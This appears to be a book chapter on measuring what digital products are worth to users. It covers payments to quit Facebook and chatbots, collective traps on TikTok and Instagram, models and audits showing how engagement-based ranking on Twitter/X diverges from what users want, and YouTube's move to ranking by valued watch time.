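The median user wanted $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, though the margins of error were wide enough that the drop may be due to chance. People who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there wanted more money. People who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less, as one would expect if those are partial substitutes for Facebook. The median in the later study of Facebook's adverts was about $31.

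The researchers valued whole categories of service, such as all search engines, by using hypothetical questions, which are much cheaper to ask. They collected nearly 65,000 answers about giving up a category for a year. In 2017 the median value was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for maps, but only $322 for social media. Video was valued at $1,173, perhaps five to ten times what people pay for a subscription. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that digital goods have made people much better off in ways that national income statistics miss.

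The amounts depend heavily on how researchers ask. In another part of the study, people picked the best and worst from lists of possible losses, some of them cuts in pay. They ranked a year without Facebook as worse than earning $10 less that year, but better than earning $100 less. At $40 a month, a year of Facebook would be worth $480. Some of the gap may come from people who seldom used Facebook. But people also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, as the students with the coffee mugs did, and a payment to leave Facebook measures what they demand to give it up.

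### What Americans say chatbots are worth

Collis and Brynjolfsson have since applied this approach to generative AI. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their estimate that Americans got about $97 billion of consumer surplus from these tools in 2024, when the main suppliers earned roughly $7 billion from them in the United States. In slides, Collis calculates the $97 billion as 82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months.

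Newer surveys give larger totals. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked 1,908 users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum between $1 and $500 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). They estimated an average value of $124.50 per user per month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million adult users. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that the total had risen to $183 billion by July 2026, entirely because of new users, while the value per user had fallen slightly.

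Nobody in these surveys had to give anything up, so hypothetical bias is a bigger worry than in the Facebook experiment. The average is also a poor guide to the typical user, since the median in March was only about $11. Half of users said they would go without every chatbot for a month for that much or less.

Most of the total therefore comes from a minority with very high valuations, and the survey can't measure how high they are. About 12 per cent of people refused even $500, and the researchers capped every valuation there. If one user in ten would also refuse $1,000, raising the cap to that amount would add $50 to the average (0.1 × 500) and about $69 billion to the yearly total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably call their cap conservative, but a figure that can rise by 40 per cent when the cap changes is a rough guide to how much chatbots help people.

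### What happened to people who left

All these payments depend on people's forecasts of life without the product. One way to check those forecasts is to pay people to leave and see what happens. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues did this for *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), in the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for that time. The 61 per cent who wanted less than $102 entered the experiment, in which a random group was paid to leave and the rest carried on as before. The researchers checked profile pages to confirm that the paid group had left.

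People who left Facebook spent less time online overall, including on other social media, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarised. They also reported higher well-being. After the four weeks ended, they used Facebook much less than the control group did.

They also wanted less money to leave again. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* puts the fall at 14 per cent. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus, because people who have tried life without Facebook value it less. But the fall is modest. It would reduce the 2016 median of $48 to about $42, and an earlier version of their paper says the later valuations still imply a substantial surplus.

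Whether the first price or the second is more accurate depends on why the price fell. In the 2019 study, people wanted 2.7 times as much to leave for two weeks as for one, as if they expected the second week to be harder. If that expectation was wrong, people were better informed when they named their price after four weeks away. But habits fade with disuse, as they did among the phone users whose bonus had ended. Someone who has lost the habit of checking Facebook may get less from it than she used to, in which case both prices were right when she gave them.

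The experiment also says nothing about the 39 per cent who wanted $102 or more, who presumably include the people Facebook helps most.

A much larger study took place around the 2020 presidential election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users (*The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, 2024). Some deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the vote, while the controls did so for only the first week. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* reports that leaving Facebook for the full six weeks improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041.

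Marginal Revolution's *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025) raises the question of how large the effect is. For one person, it is small. If scores on the index follow a bell curve, someone exactly in the middle would move up to about the 52nd percentile. The control group also took a week off, so the full effect of leaving may be somewhat larger. On the other hand, both experiments took place in the weeks before an American election, which may be an unusually good time to be off Facebook. The Facebook effect seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

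People ask for $30 to $50 to leave Facebook for a month, and those who do leave feel slightly better. These findings can both be true because a mood index leaves out a lot of what people want from Facebook, such as news or photographs of a cousin's baby. People may also have misjudged how they would feel. But the payments and the mood index are both limited to comparing staying on Facebook with leaving it while everyone else stays.

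### Leaving alone and leaving together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked what people would want if everyone around them left too. They ran online experiments with more than 1,000 students at American colleges in the summer of 2023, first about TikTok and then about Instagram.

The researchers began with the usual question of how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks if everyone else kept using theirs. She named a minimum payment, and the researchers drew an offer at random. She would get the offer only if it was at least as high as her minimum, so she had no reason to exaggerate. Then they described a larger study, which they would run if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at her university. They asked how much she would need to be paid to leave if all the other participants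 had also received an offer to leave. Finally, they asked whether she would want all the participants, including herself, to deactivate, and how much she would pay for that or need to be paid to accept it.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, also includes answers to a survey question, shown in the last row below. All the figures are for people who used the app.

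| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed when others also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who valued the app's existence negatively | 60% | 46% |
| Share who said they would prefer a world without it | 33% | 57% |

About nine in ten users wanted to be paid to leave an app while other students stayed. But on average, the same users would have paid to have everyone on campus leave, themselves included. Students who didn't use the apps wanted this even more. Among those not on TikTok, 83 per cent would have paid something for everyone else to leave it. Including their answers raises the average amount students would have paid from $24 to $43.

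On a hypothetical campus of 1,000 identical students, each student is $5 worse off when everyone uses the app than when nobody does. A student who leaves alone is $30 worse off than if nobody used it, because she misses the invitations and doesn't get the jokes.

If she is the only one to leave, she goes from −$5 to −$30, so she asks for $25. An economist who adds up these payments, which is the standard method, will report that the app gives the campus $25,000 of consumer surplus. But every student would be $5 better off if the app didn't exist, so its true contribution is −$5,000.

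In general,

payment to leave alone = value of the app's existence − position of someone left out,

which here is 25 = −5 − (−30). The usual method assumes that a person who is left out is at 0, just as she would be if the app had never existed. That is fair enough for a navigation app. When it isn't true, an app can raise the payment people demand by making life worse for anyone who isn't on it.

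Applying the same formula to the TikTok averages gives 55 = −24 − (−79). This means the average user expected to be $79 worse off if she alone left TikTok for four weeks than if the whole campus did. The figure is rough, partly because TikTok would still exist outside the campus.

Each student does what is best for her given what the others do, and her choices would pass Samuelson's test. The story doesn't require weak willpower or bad forecasts. She is in much the same position as the two friends who would both rather be on app A, and as Sen's prisoners, because she can't choose whether her friends have accounts.

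To see how a campus gets into this position, suppose that being on the app always leaves a student at −5, while being off it leaves her at −30 times the share of other students who use it. When a tenth of the others use it, staying off leaves her at −3, so she stays off. Once more than a sixth use it, staying off leaves her below −5, so she joins. A minority of students who really like the app could be enough to push use past that point.

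Getting out is harder. If a campaign persuaded two-thirds of the students to quit, each quitter would be at −10 and would do better to go back. For the departure to last, more than five-sixths of the campus would have to leave together. The threshold might be lower for a small group. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that value on these platforms comes from connections with particular people. A student who cares only about her six closest friends needs only those six to leave with her.

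The chatbot estimates have the same gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each person about her own access to AI tools, and they say their estimates don't account for externalities. Almost half of the respondents used the tools for work. A job applicant may want a chatbot to polish her cover letter mainly because the other applicants have one, and she might be just as happy if no applicant had one. For other uses, such as looking up a recipe, it doesn't matter to her whether anyone else has a chatbot.

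### How well the trap stands up

The mass deactivation was not certain to happen, so the students could have treated the question about it as hypothetical. On average, they gave the Instagram version about a 45 per cent chance of going ahead. However, those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even less, so disbelief is unlikely to explain the result. Bursztyn and colleagues also point out that some students would have stayed on the app anyway, so their estimates may understate how little students valued its existence.

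More awkwardly, students may not have been thinking of themselves. Someone might pay to get her classmates off TikTok because she disapproves of it, dislikes big technology companies or worries about her younger friends. Sen would say her answer then reveals sympathy or commitment, not how the app affects her own life. The researchers tested part of this by asking the same questions about map apps. Students put a large positive value on the existence of these apps, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without them. This makes it unlikely that a general dislike of phones or the wording of the questions explains the TikTok answers. It doesn't rule out worry about what TikTok does to other people, since hardly anyone has that worry about maps.

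Users' reasons for staying give some support to the idea that they are trapped. Among Instagram users who wished the app did not exist, 76 per cent said they used it mainly for fear of missing out. Among TikTok users who wished the same about TikTok, 40 per cent gave that reason, and the others mentioned reasons such as entertainment and information, which a person can enjoy without having friends on the app.

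The TikTok results are also somewhat inconsistent. By the money measure, 60 per cent of users would be better off without it, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps students would enjoy a month's break from TikTok if the whole campus took it together, but would not want to lose it for good. For Instagram, the survey share was higher than the share from the money measure. It seems safe to say that a large minority of users, and perhaps a majority, are in a trap, but the evidence isn't good enough for a more exact figure.

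College students are also an extreme case. They live close together, many are still making friends, and much of their social life probably happens on these apps, so their valuations depend heavily on what the people around them use. In the 2019 study's European laboratory experiment, students wanted a median of €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month and only €6.79 to give up Instagram. The Facebook studies covered a far wider range of people, but they asked only about quitting on their own. A retired man who uses Facebook to follow a gardening group may not mind when other people join.

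In the campus example, leaving by yourself is much worse than staying. Yet the people whom Allcott and his co-authors paid to deactivate Facebook left more or less by themselves and reported feeling a bit better. They were different people on a different app, and anyone who expected to suffer badly would have asked for more than $102 and so stayed out of the experiment. But the result suggests that some people overestimate how bad missing out would be. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the harm to non-users could come from real exclusion or from misperception.

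How to help people depends on whether being left out is as bad as they expect. If it is, they need a way to leave together. If it isn't, trying a month off on their own may be enough, and some of them won't go back.

Leaving together would also hurt the people who like these apps. Among the students, 40 per cent of TikTok users and 54 per cent of Instagram users placed a zero or positive value on the app's existence, and the averages don't show how many would be sorry to lose it. A ban that made the average student $24 better off for a month could still take away something that matters a great deal to a lonely student whose friends are all online. The average also gives more weight to students with money, because it counts people by how much they would pay. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad restrictions make sense for adults. They are more interested in features that make it unpleasant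 to be without an account, and in voluntary agreements to stay off together. Some of them have a stake in the second idea because they founded Nomo, a company that works with retailers to organise shared breaks from social media.

Their examples of such features include TikTok hiding comments from people without an account and X blocking full threads. Suppose the recipe app hosts dinner invitations, and the team lets only members see who is coming. More people join, open the app more often, and would want more money to leave it, even if nobody likes it more than before. An A/B test among existing users would miss the harm, which falls on people who aren't in the test. The team would be more likely to find it by asking both members and non-members whether they would prefer the guest list to be open to everyone.

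## Twitter's timeline and the difference between engagement and value

People can spend longer on an app than they want to, even without any influence from their friends. A team that wished its users well would want to know when this was happening. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that usage data may not show this, however much of it the team has.

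They start with a party where a guest absent-mindedly eats almost a whole bowl of potato chips. The host sees the empty bowl and kindly refills it, but the guest was hoping he would move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right, even though it would have been just as empty.

### A platform that sees only session length

In the model, a person scrolls through items such as posts or videos, and two selves share control of what she does. The reflective self gets some value from each item and thinks ahead about when to leave. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If that item is tempting enough, she goes on to the next one before her reflective self has considered leaving.

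Four numbers describe a user's visit. Each item is worth *v* on average while her reflective self is interested, and the time it takes would be worth *W* if she spent it elsewhere. After each item, her reflective self wants to continue with probability *q*, and her impulsive self continues regardless with probability *p*. Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

The visit has two phases. While her reflective self is interested, she gains *v* − *W* from each item. Her interest ends after any given item with probability 1 − *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Then she would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to tempt her. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*, because she gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the two phases gives

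expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

If the expected utility is negative, she doesn't visit at all, and the length is zero.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users better off, not to earn advertising revenue, but it can observe how long they stay and not how much they gain. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Average items viewed | Average utility |
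|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

As a team makes its content more tempting, sessions grow from 5 items to 10, while the user's gain falls from 5 to 0. If *p* goes above 5/6, the user expects to lose by visiting, so she quits and her sessions drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who announce that they are deleting their accounts. They also prove that when only *p* varies, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero gain.

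If a team raises *q* to 0.9 by keeping users interested for longer, sessions also double from 5 items to 10, but users gain twice as much as before. This redesign and the tempting one would get the same result in an A/B test that measured average session length.

Inferring what people want from what they do is called the inversion problem. Looking at every session instead of the average doesn't solve it here, because swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. For example, a user with a *q* of 0.8 and a *p* of 0.75 views 8 items on average and gains 2. A user with a *q* of 0.75 and a *p* of 0.8 has the same distribution of session lengths but gains nothing.

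### When longer sessions are good for users

Removing everything tempting would be a mistake, because tempting content is often more enjoyable too. Suppose raising *p* also raises the value of each item, so that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, with *q* at 0.8 and *W* at 1 as before. The user is then best off when *p* is 0.5. She views 6 items and gains 6, compared with a gain of 5 from content that doesn't tempt her at all. If the team keeps raising *p* to about 0.9, sessions reach about 13.6 items, but her gain falls to zero. So longer sessions are a good sign at first and a bad one later, and the team can't tell from session lengths when this changes.

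Sessions can also get longer without temptation if people take longer to get what they came for, as Bing's users did after the bug. Suppose the recipe app replaces its short video on poaching an egg with a series of ten. If this lowers *v* from 2 to 1.2 and raises *q* from 0.8 to 0.9, with *p* at zero, users will watch 10 items instead of 5, but their gain will fall from 5 to 2.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, a platform that pursues longer sessions can miss the best content for users in only two ways. The content it ends up with is either more tempting than the best content, or holds users' interest for longer but is worth less per item. They also prove a converse that defenders of following behaviour can use. If nothing on the platform is very tempting and all of it is worth about the same, the content with the longest sessions is close to the best for users. A dictionary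 app might meet these conditions, but an endless feed of short videos probably doesn't.

### Data that would tell the difference

The team could survey a small sample of users after their visits. In the last row of the table, where *q* is 0.9 and *p* is zero, visits of 1, 10 and 30 items leave the user 1, 10 and 30 better off. In the row above, where *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 5/6, a visit of 1 item also leaves her 1 better off, but a visit of 10 items leaves her only about 0.3 better off, and a visit of 30 items leaves her about 5 worse off. The average visit is equally long in both cases, but satisfaction rises with length in the last row and falls with length in the row above. A few thousand answers might be enough to show which case applies.

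The platform could also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. They would want to see 10 items in one case and 5 in the other, but would see 10 in both. The gap between what people want to see and what they do see is a useful measure of temptation, but minimizing it is a poor goal, because people who never open the app have no unwanted time on it. When tempting content was also more enjoyable, the user was best off with one unwanted item per visit.

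The team could count visitors without surveying anyone. Suppose a second user has a busier life, with a *W* of 1.2, and the original content is worth 4 to her per visit. If the team raises *p* to 0.8, each visit leaves her 0.8 worse off, so she stops coming, while the first user's sessions grow from 5 items to 9. Raising *q* to 0.9 instead would have made each visit worth 8 to her. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are therefore a warning.

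A team can also learn from how users respond to features such as break reminders and autoplay. If many users leave as soon as a reminder suggests a break, probably only temptation was keeping them there. If autoplay lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip probably does more to make people want to keep watching. To draw these conclusions, the team has to make its own assumptions about how reminders and autoplay affect people.

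In the model, every item comes from the same pool, the platform doesn't adjust the pool during a visit, and past use doesn't create habits, although habits accounted for much of the overuse that Allcott and his co-authors estimated. The model's user also knows how much she stands to gain or lose from a visit, whereas the phone users they studied slightly underestimated how long they would spend. This difference matters for the prediction that people will quit. If *p* is 0.85 and she thinks it is 0.8, she expects to gain 1 from each visit, so she keeps coming back even though she actually loses about 0.67, and the team never sees the collapse in use that should have alerted it.

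Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective self is right. In their model, anything a user watches after her reflective self has had enough is worthless, even if she is laughing at it. Someone who thinks laughter is part of a good evening could accept all of the mathematics and still value long sessions more highly.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

The model shows that engagement and value can diverge, but not that they do on any actual platform. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for a divergence on Twitter, five months before it became X.

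Twitter's main feed ranked tweets by predicted engagement. According to code the company released in spring 2023, the algorithm estimated how likely a user was to respond to a tweet in each of ten ways, such as replying, retweeting or staying on it for at least two minutes. Users could switch to a feed that showed only tweets from accounts they followed, newest first.

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, about half of whom took part more than once. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged how angry the author was, how the tweet made them feel and whether it was political. They also said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it (yes, no or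 indifferent).

The newest-first feed is a baseline that accounts for whom people follow. Someone who follows angry columnists will see angry tweets in either feed, so only the difference between the feeds can be due to the ranking. The last column of the table below gives that difference in standard deviations, which measure how much users ordinarily differ from one another.

| | Newest first | Ranked by engagement | Difference |
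|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (five steps, from 0) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Reader's anger (five steps, from 0) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Distance from the political centre (0 to 2) | 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.24 |
| Tweets hostile to the author's political opponents | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Wanted by the reader, all tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wanted by the reader, political tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

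Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier, more partisan and more hostile. Among political tweets, the authors' anger was 0.75 standard deviations higher. Readers also felt worse about the other political side after reading tweets from the ranked feed. These tweets left them angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also slightly happier, so the ranking seems to have favoured tweets that provoked any strong feeling. The results were similar when Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4, rather than readers, judge the tweets.

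Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so anyone judging by time spent would prefer it to the chronological one. But when users were asked which tweets they wanted to see, they preferred those in the ranked feed only slightly, and they wanted its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The two feeds contained about the same number of political tweets, so the algorithm presumably did somewhat better on other subjects.

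These differences in what people wanted are small, though. Even for the political tweets in the ranked feed, the share of "yes" answers was about 47 percentage points higher than the share of "no" answers. The audit is good evidence that ranking by engagement picked political tweets that people wanted a little less than the newest ones, but it doesn't support the idea that Twitter was filling people's feeds with tweets they didn't want to see.

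The newest-first feed is not what people would choose on reflection either. It favours whoever posts most often, which in this study meant news organisations. The participants were also younger than Twitter's users in general, and 56 per cent were Democrats, compared with 43 per cent of frequent users in a 2020 national survey. They were paid to consider every tweet, many of which they would normally have scrolled past.

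### Ranking by what people say they want

The researchers then used the answers to simulate a different feed. For each person, they took the twenty or so tweets she had rated and picked the ten she had most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed was happier than the ranked one and less angry, partisan and hostile.

The feed was less hostile mostly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The feed was also less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. So a platform that ranked by stated preference might give people a calmer feed that rarely contradicted them. It also might not improve how they see the other side, since readers' feelings about it didn't differ significantly between this feed and the ranked one.

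Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and others. There, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own race or religion than ranking by stated preference did. The preference for one's own group on Facebook therefore looked like a reflex that people would correct if they stopped to think. On Twitter, people still preferred their own political side when asked, so that preference may be part of what they want on reflection. It could still be bad for the country, but that is a different problem from an app exploiting people's impulses.

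The pool held only twenty tweets, and the engagement algorithm had already picked half of them, while Twitter could choose from many thousands. People might well have wanted to see courteous tweets from the other side if the pool had contained any. Because people had only three possible answers, many tweets must have tied. When the researchers broke ties against hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell a long way and people didn't see more of their own side. At least on this small scale, a feed could respect what each person said she wanted and choose among tied tweets for another purpose.

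### Whether to believe the answers

A defender of engagement can reply that survey answers are biased too, because few people like to admit that they enjoy seeing their opponents insulted. On this view, clicks accurately reflect what users want, while the survey shows only how they would like to see themselves.

The design rules out the simplest kinds of response bias. The same people rated both feeds, with the tweets mixed together, so a habit of saying yes to everything, or careless answers when tired, would affect both feeds about equally. But a reluctance to admit to enjoying anger would affect the ranked feed more, because it contained more anger. The questionnaire may have made this worse by also asking whether each tweet was hostile and how angry it made the reader, which could have prompted readers to disapprove.

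But the simulated feed is evidence against this explanation. If people had been giving whatever answer sounded respectable, they should have rejected attacks on the other side. That kind of hostility hardly fell, so they seem to have been willing to ask for it. They mostly rejected hostility towards themselves, and it is easy to believe that this preference was sincere.

The question was also easy to answer well because it was about a tweet the person had just read and required no forecast, though a wrong answer still had no consequences for that person. The answers are best treated as a second measurement, with different faults from engagement. A builder can be fairly confident when engagement and stated preference agree. If they disagree, as they did on politics, the builder has a reason to investigate before showing people more of the same.

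Survey answers are far scarcer than clicks, so a platform can't easily rank every post by them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find the kinds of content for which engagement is a good guide to value, and then relying on engagement for that content. This puts less weight on any single answer. Several companies have put survey answers directly into their rankings.

The feed people choose is another sign of what they prefer, but a less reliable one when one feed is the default. In the summer of 2023, 76 per cent of the X users in a large experiment were using the ranked feed and 24 per cent the newest-first feed. The ranked feed was the default, so many of the 76 per cent may have had no preference, as with the retirement plans.

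### Switching the algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested how X's two feeds affect people over time. They paid 4,965 active users in the United States to use one of the feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. Some therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already had.

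Switching the algorithm on increased engagement. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, 82 per cent of those moved to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed. The move had no detectable effect on life satisfaction. It made people's political opinions more conservative by about 0.12 standard deviations, for example on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off did not change opinions, and engagement fell by too little to rule out chance.

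The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them more posts from conservative activists and far fewer from news organisations, and some users began to follow the activists. People who switched away from the ranked feed still followed the same accounts, so they continued to see much of the same material. However, those who started on the newest-first feed had deliberately chosen it, and they may differ from other users in ways that also affect how they react.

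If this explanation is right, Milli's audit probably understates the ranking's influence. The audit used the newest-first feed to represent users' own choices, but Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm had helped shape those choices for years. In the later experiment, seven weeks with the ranked feed raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in people's newest-first feeds by 9 percentage points.

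A/B tests can also miss the effects of recommendations that users have already acted on. Suppose the recipe team tests how its recommendations affect people by switching them off for a random 1 per cent of users. If those users have already subscribed to all the cake channels that the app recommended, little will change, and the team may conclude that recommendations don't matter. It would learn more by withholding them from a random group of new users.

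### Re-ranking a live feed

Other researchers have changed the order of posts instead of switching the whole algorithm on or off. In an experiment published in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down X's ranked feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt less hostile to the other party. On the usual measure, a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate each party from 0 to 100, the gap between their ratings shrank by 2.1 degrees.

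Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger version for six months around the 2024 presidential election. It covered 9,386 people and three platforms: X, Facebook and Reddit. The researchers compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives:

- moving posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning
- doing the same while also moving down insults and moral outrage
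- replacing some political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the two parties
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to find valuable
- adding news on topics that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum

Together, these changes narrowed the gap on the feeling thermometer by about 1.5 degrees. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. The changes had no detectable effect on well-being or on how much people knew about the news, even among those who had been shown more news.

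All of these effects are small, and only three of the ten planned outcomes showed a significant change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. A platform that made the same change for everyone might see larger effects, partly because people who write posts would adapt to it.

### Where the results conflict

Milli found that tweets from the ranked feed made people feel worse about their political opponents, but Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks of the ranked feed had no effect on hostility between the parties. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram also found no effect when it replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first one. The bad feeling people have straight after reading a tweet may fade. Switching feeds also changes many things at once. The ranked feed on X had more entertainment, less news and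 more activists, and some of these differences may offset others. Piccardi and Stray changed the amount of hostile or constructive material more directly. Stray and colleagues found an effect of only 0.027 standard deviations on their full index of hostility, which a study as small as Gauthier's could easily have missed. The results can therefore be reconciled, and the safest reading is that feeds have a real but small effect on how people feel about the other party.

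X's algorithm keeps people on the site longer than the newest-first feed does, but four of Stray's five alternatives appeared to keep them there longer still. (The fourth in the list, which aimed for posts that both parties would value, reduced their time on X.) Both findings can be true because a ranking can hold attention better than the newest-first feed without being the best possible at it. So even a company that has spent years optimising its feed can't assume that every improvement for users or society will reduce engagement.

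The results on users' experience are harder to explain. In Stray's experiment, reported experience declined even though feeds had less partisan hostility. This is surprising because Milli's participants wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the newest ones. The decline came mostly from adding news posts and posts that contradicted stereotypes. Both kinds came from accounts that people didn't follow and may have replaced posts they cared about, and news is often depressing. Moving insults and outrage down the feed reduced hostility by about as much as adding news did, with no significant decline or clear improvement in users' experience.

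Stray's team had its own aim, which was to reduce hostility between parties. That may be worth doing even if users notice no benefit, because much of the harm from hostility falls on other people. But this is an argument about externalities, not evidence that the new feeds gave users more of what they wanted. None of these experiments ranked a live feed by each user's own answers about what they wanted to see, so they don't establish whether people would keep using such a feed or still be glad of it after six months.

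## How YouTube and Facebook changed what their rankings maximise

YouTube and Facebook have each changed the target of their rankings after finding that the old one favoured things people didn't much want. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, draw on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms to describe how such rankings work. The core of a typical ranking is a weighted sum of predictions about how a person will respond to a post:

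score = *w*<sub>1</sub> × chance of a click + *w*<sub>2</sub> × chance of a comment + *w*<sub>3</sub> × expected minutes + …

The platform calculates this score for each person and each post, then shows each person the highest-scoring posts first. Real formulas often have hundreds more terms. Somebody has to choose the weights, and data can only partly guide that choice. Comparing many sets of weights would take many long experiments, and ordinary usage records are misleading because people who comment a lot differ from other people in other ways.

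A company also maximises things outside its ranking formula. It may use clicks to decide whether to launch a change after a week or two, a different measure to judge a team's work over six to twelve months, and daily users or revenue as the goal for the whole firm. It can change the formula without changing these other goals.

### From clicks to minutes

In early 2011 Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations. His team used machine learning to pick the videos that would get the most clicks, and views surged. But according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, people often switched quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones.

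YouTube later gave the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights from Wimbledon. He clicks on a thumbnail that promises the match and finds somebody in a bedroom talking about it. He tries the next video and finds the same kind of thing. Each video he didn't want still adds a click, much as Bing's useless results added queries.

In March 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by the time people spent watching. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared the old method to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to the channel. Businessworld reports that views fell by almost 20 per cent in a day, but watch time rose and most of the videos with misleading thumbnails and titles started to disappear. YouTube also reported that more people kept coming back in the long run.

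Goodrow explained the change to WNYC Studios by comparing it to shopping for a camera. A salesperson can tell you which camera most people buy, but knowing how much the buyers liked it afterwards would be more useful. Watch time is a better measure than clicks because people have seen some of the video by the time they stop. But it doesn't record whether they liked the video, just as knowing how long each buyer kept handling the camera wouldn't tell you whether they liked it.

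At the time, YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that viewers were happier with what they found, and said it would also bring in more revenue for video creators. It later acknowledged exceptions. The executive who wrote YouTube's account of the system admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. PPC Land (2026) reports another example from Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, who described a viewer who keeps watching a video for a payoff that never comes.

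YouTube therefore began to measure what it calls valued watch time. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the minutes they watched only if they give it four or five.

Suppose the recipe app shows three cake videos to 1,000 people each. The first has a thumbnail of an exploding cake that never appears in the video. The second shows how to make a sponge. The third promises a spectacular cake but repeatedly delays showing it come out of the oven.

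| Video | Clicks | Average minutes per click | Total minutes | Share giving 4 or 5 stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding cake | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Sponge | 60 | 4 | 240 | 70% | 168 |
| Delayed cake | 60 | 8 | 480 | 20% | 96 |

The exploding cake wins on clicks and the delayed cake on minutes. The sponge wins only when the app counts ratings as well.

Viewers may give high ratings to misleading videos. YouTube points out, for example, that a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube pays people to assess news and information videos, trains a model on their judgements, and demotes videos that it considers misleading. Goodrow told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction is the system's most important aim "after responsibility". This priority may well be right, but it overrides what some viewers want for the sake of accuracy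 and other people.

### How a few answers score every video

Most viewers never rate anything, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it does get and uses it to predict what everyone else would have answered. It keeps some answers out of the training to check the predictions against them.

Meta (2026) gives more detail about a similar system for Facebook Reels, its feed of short videos. Meta picks viewing sessions at random and asks people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. It converts the answers to yes or no and weights them to correct for some kinds of people being less likely to reply.

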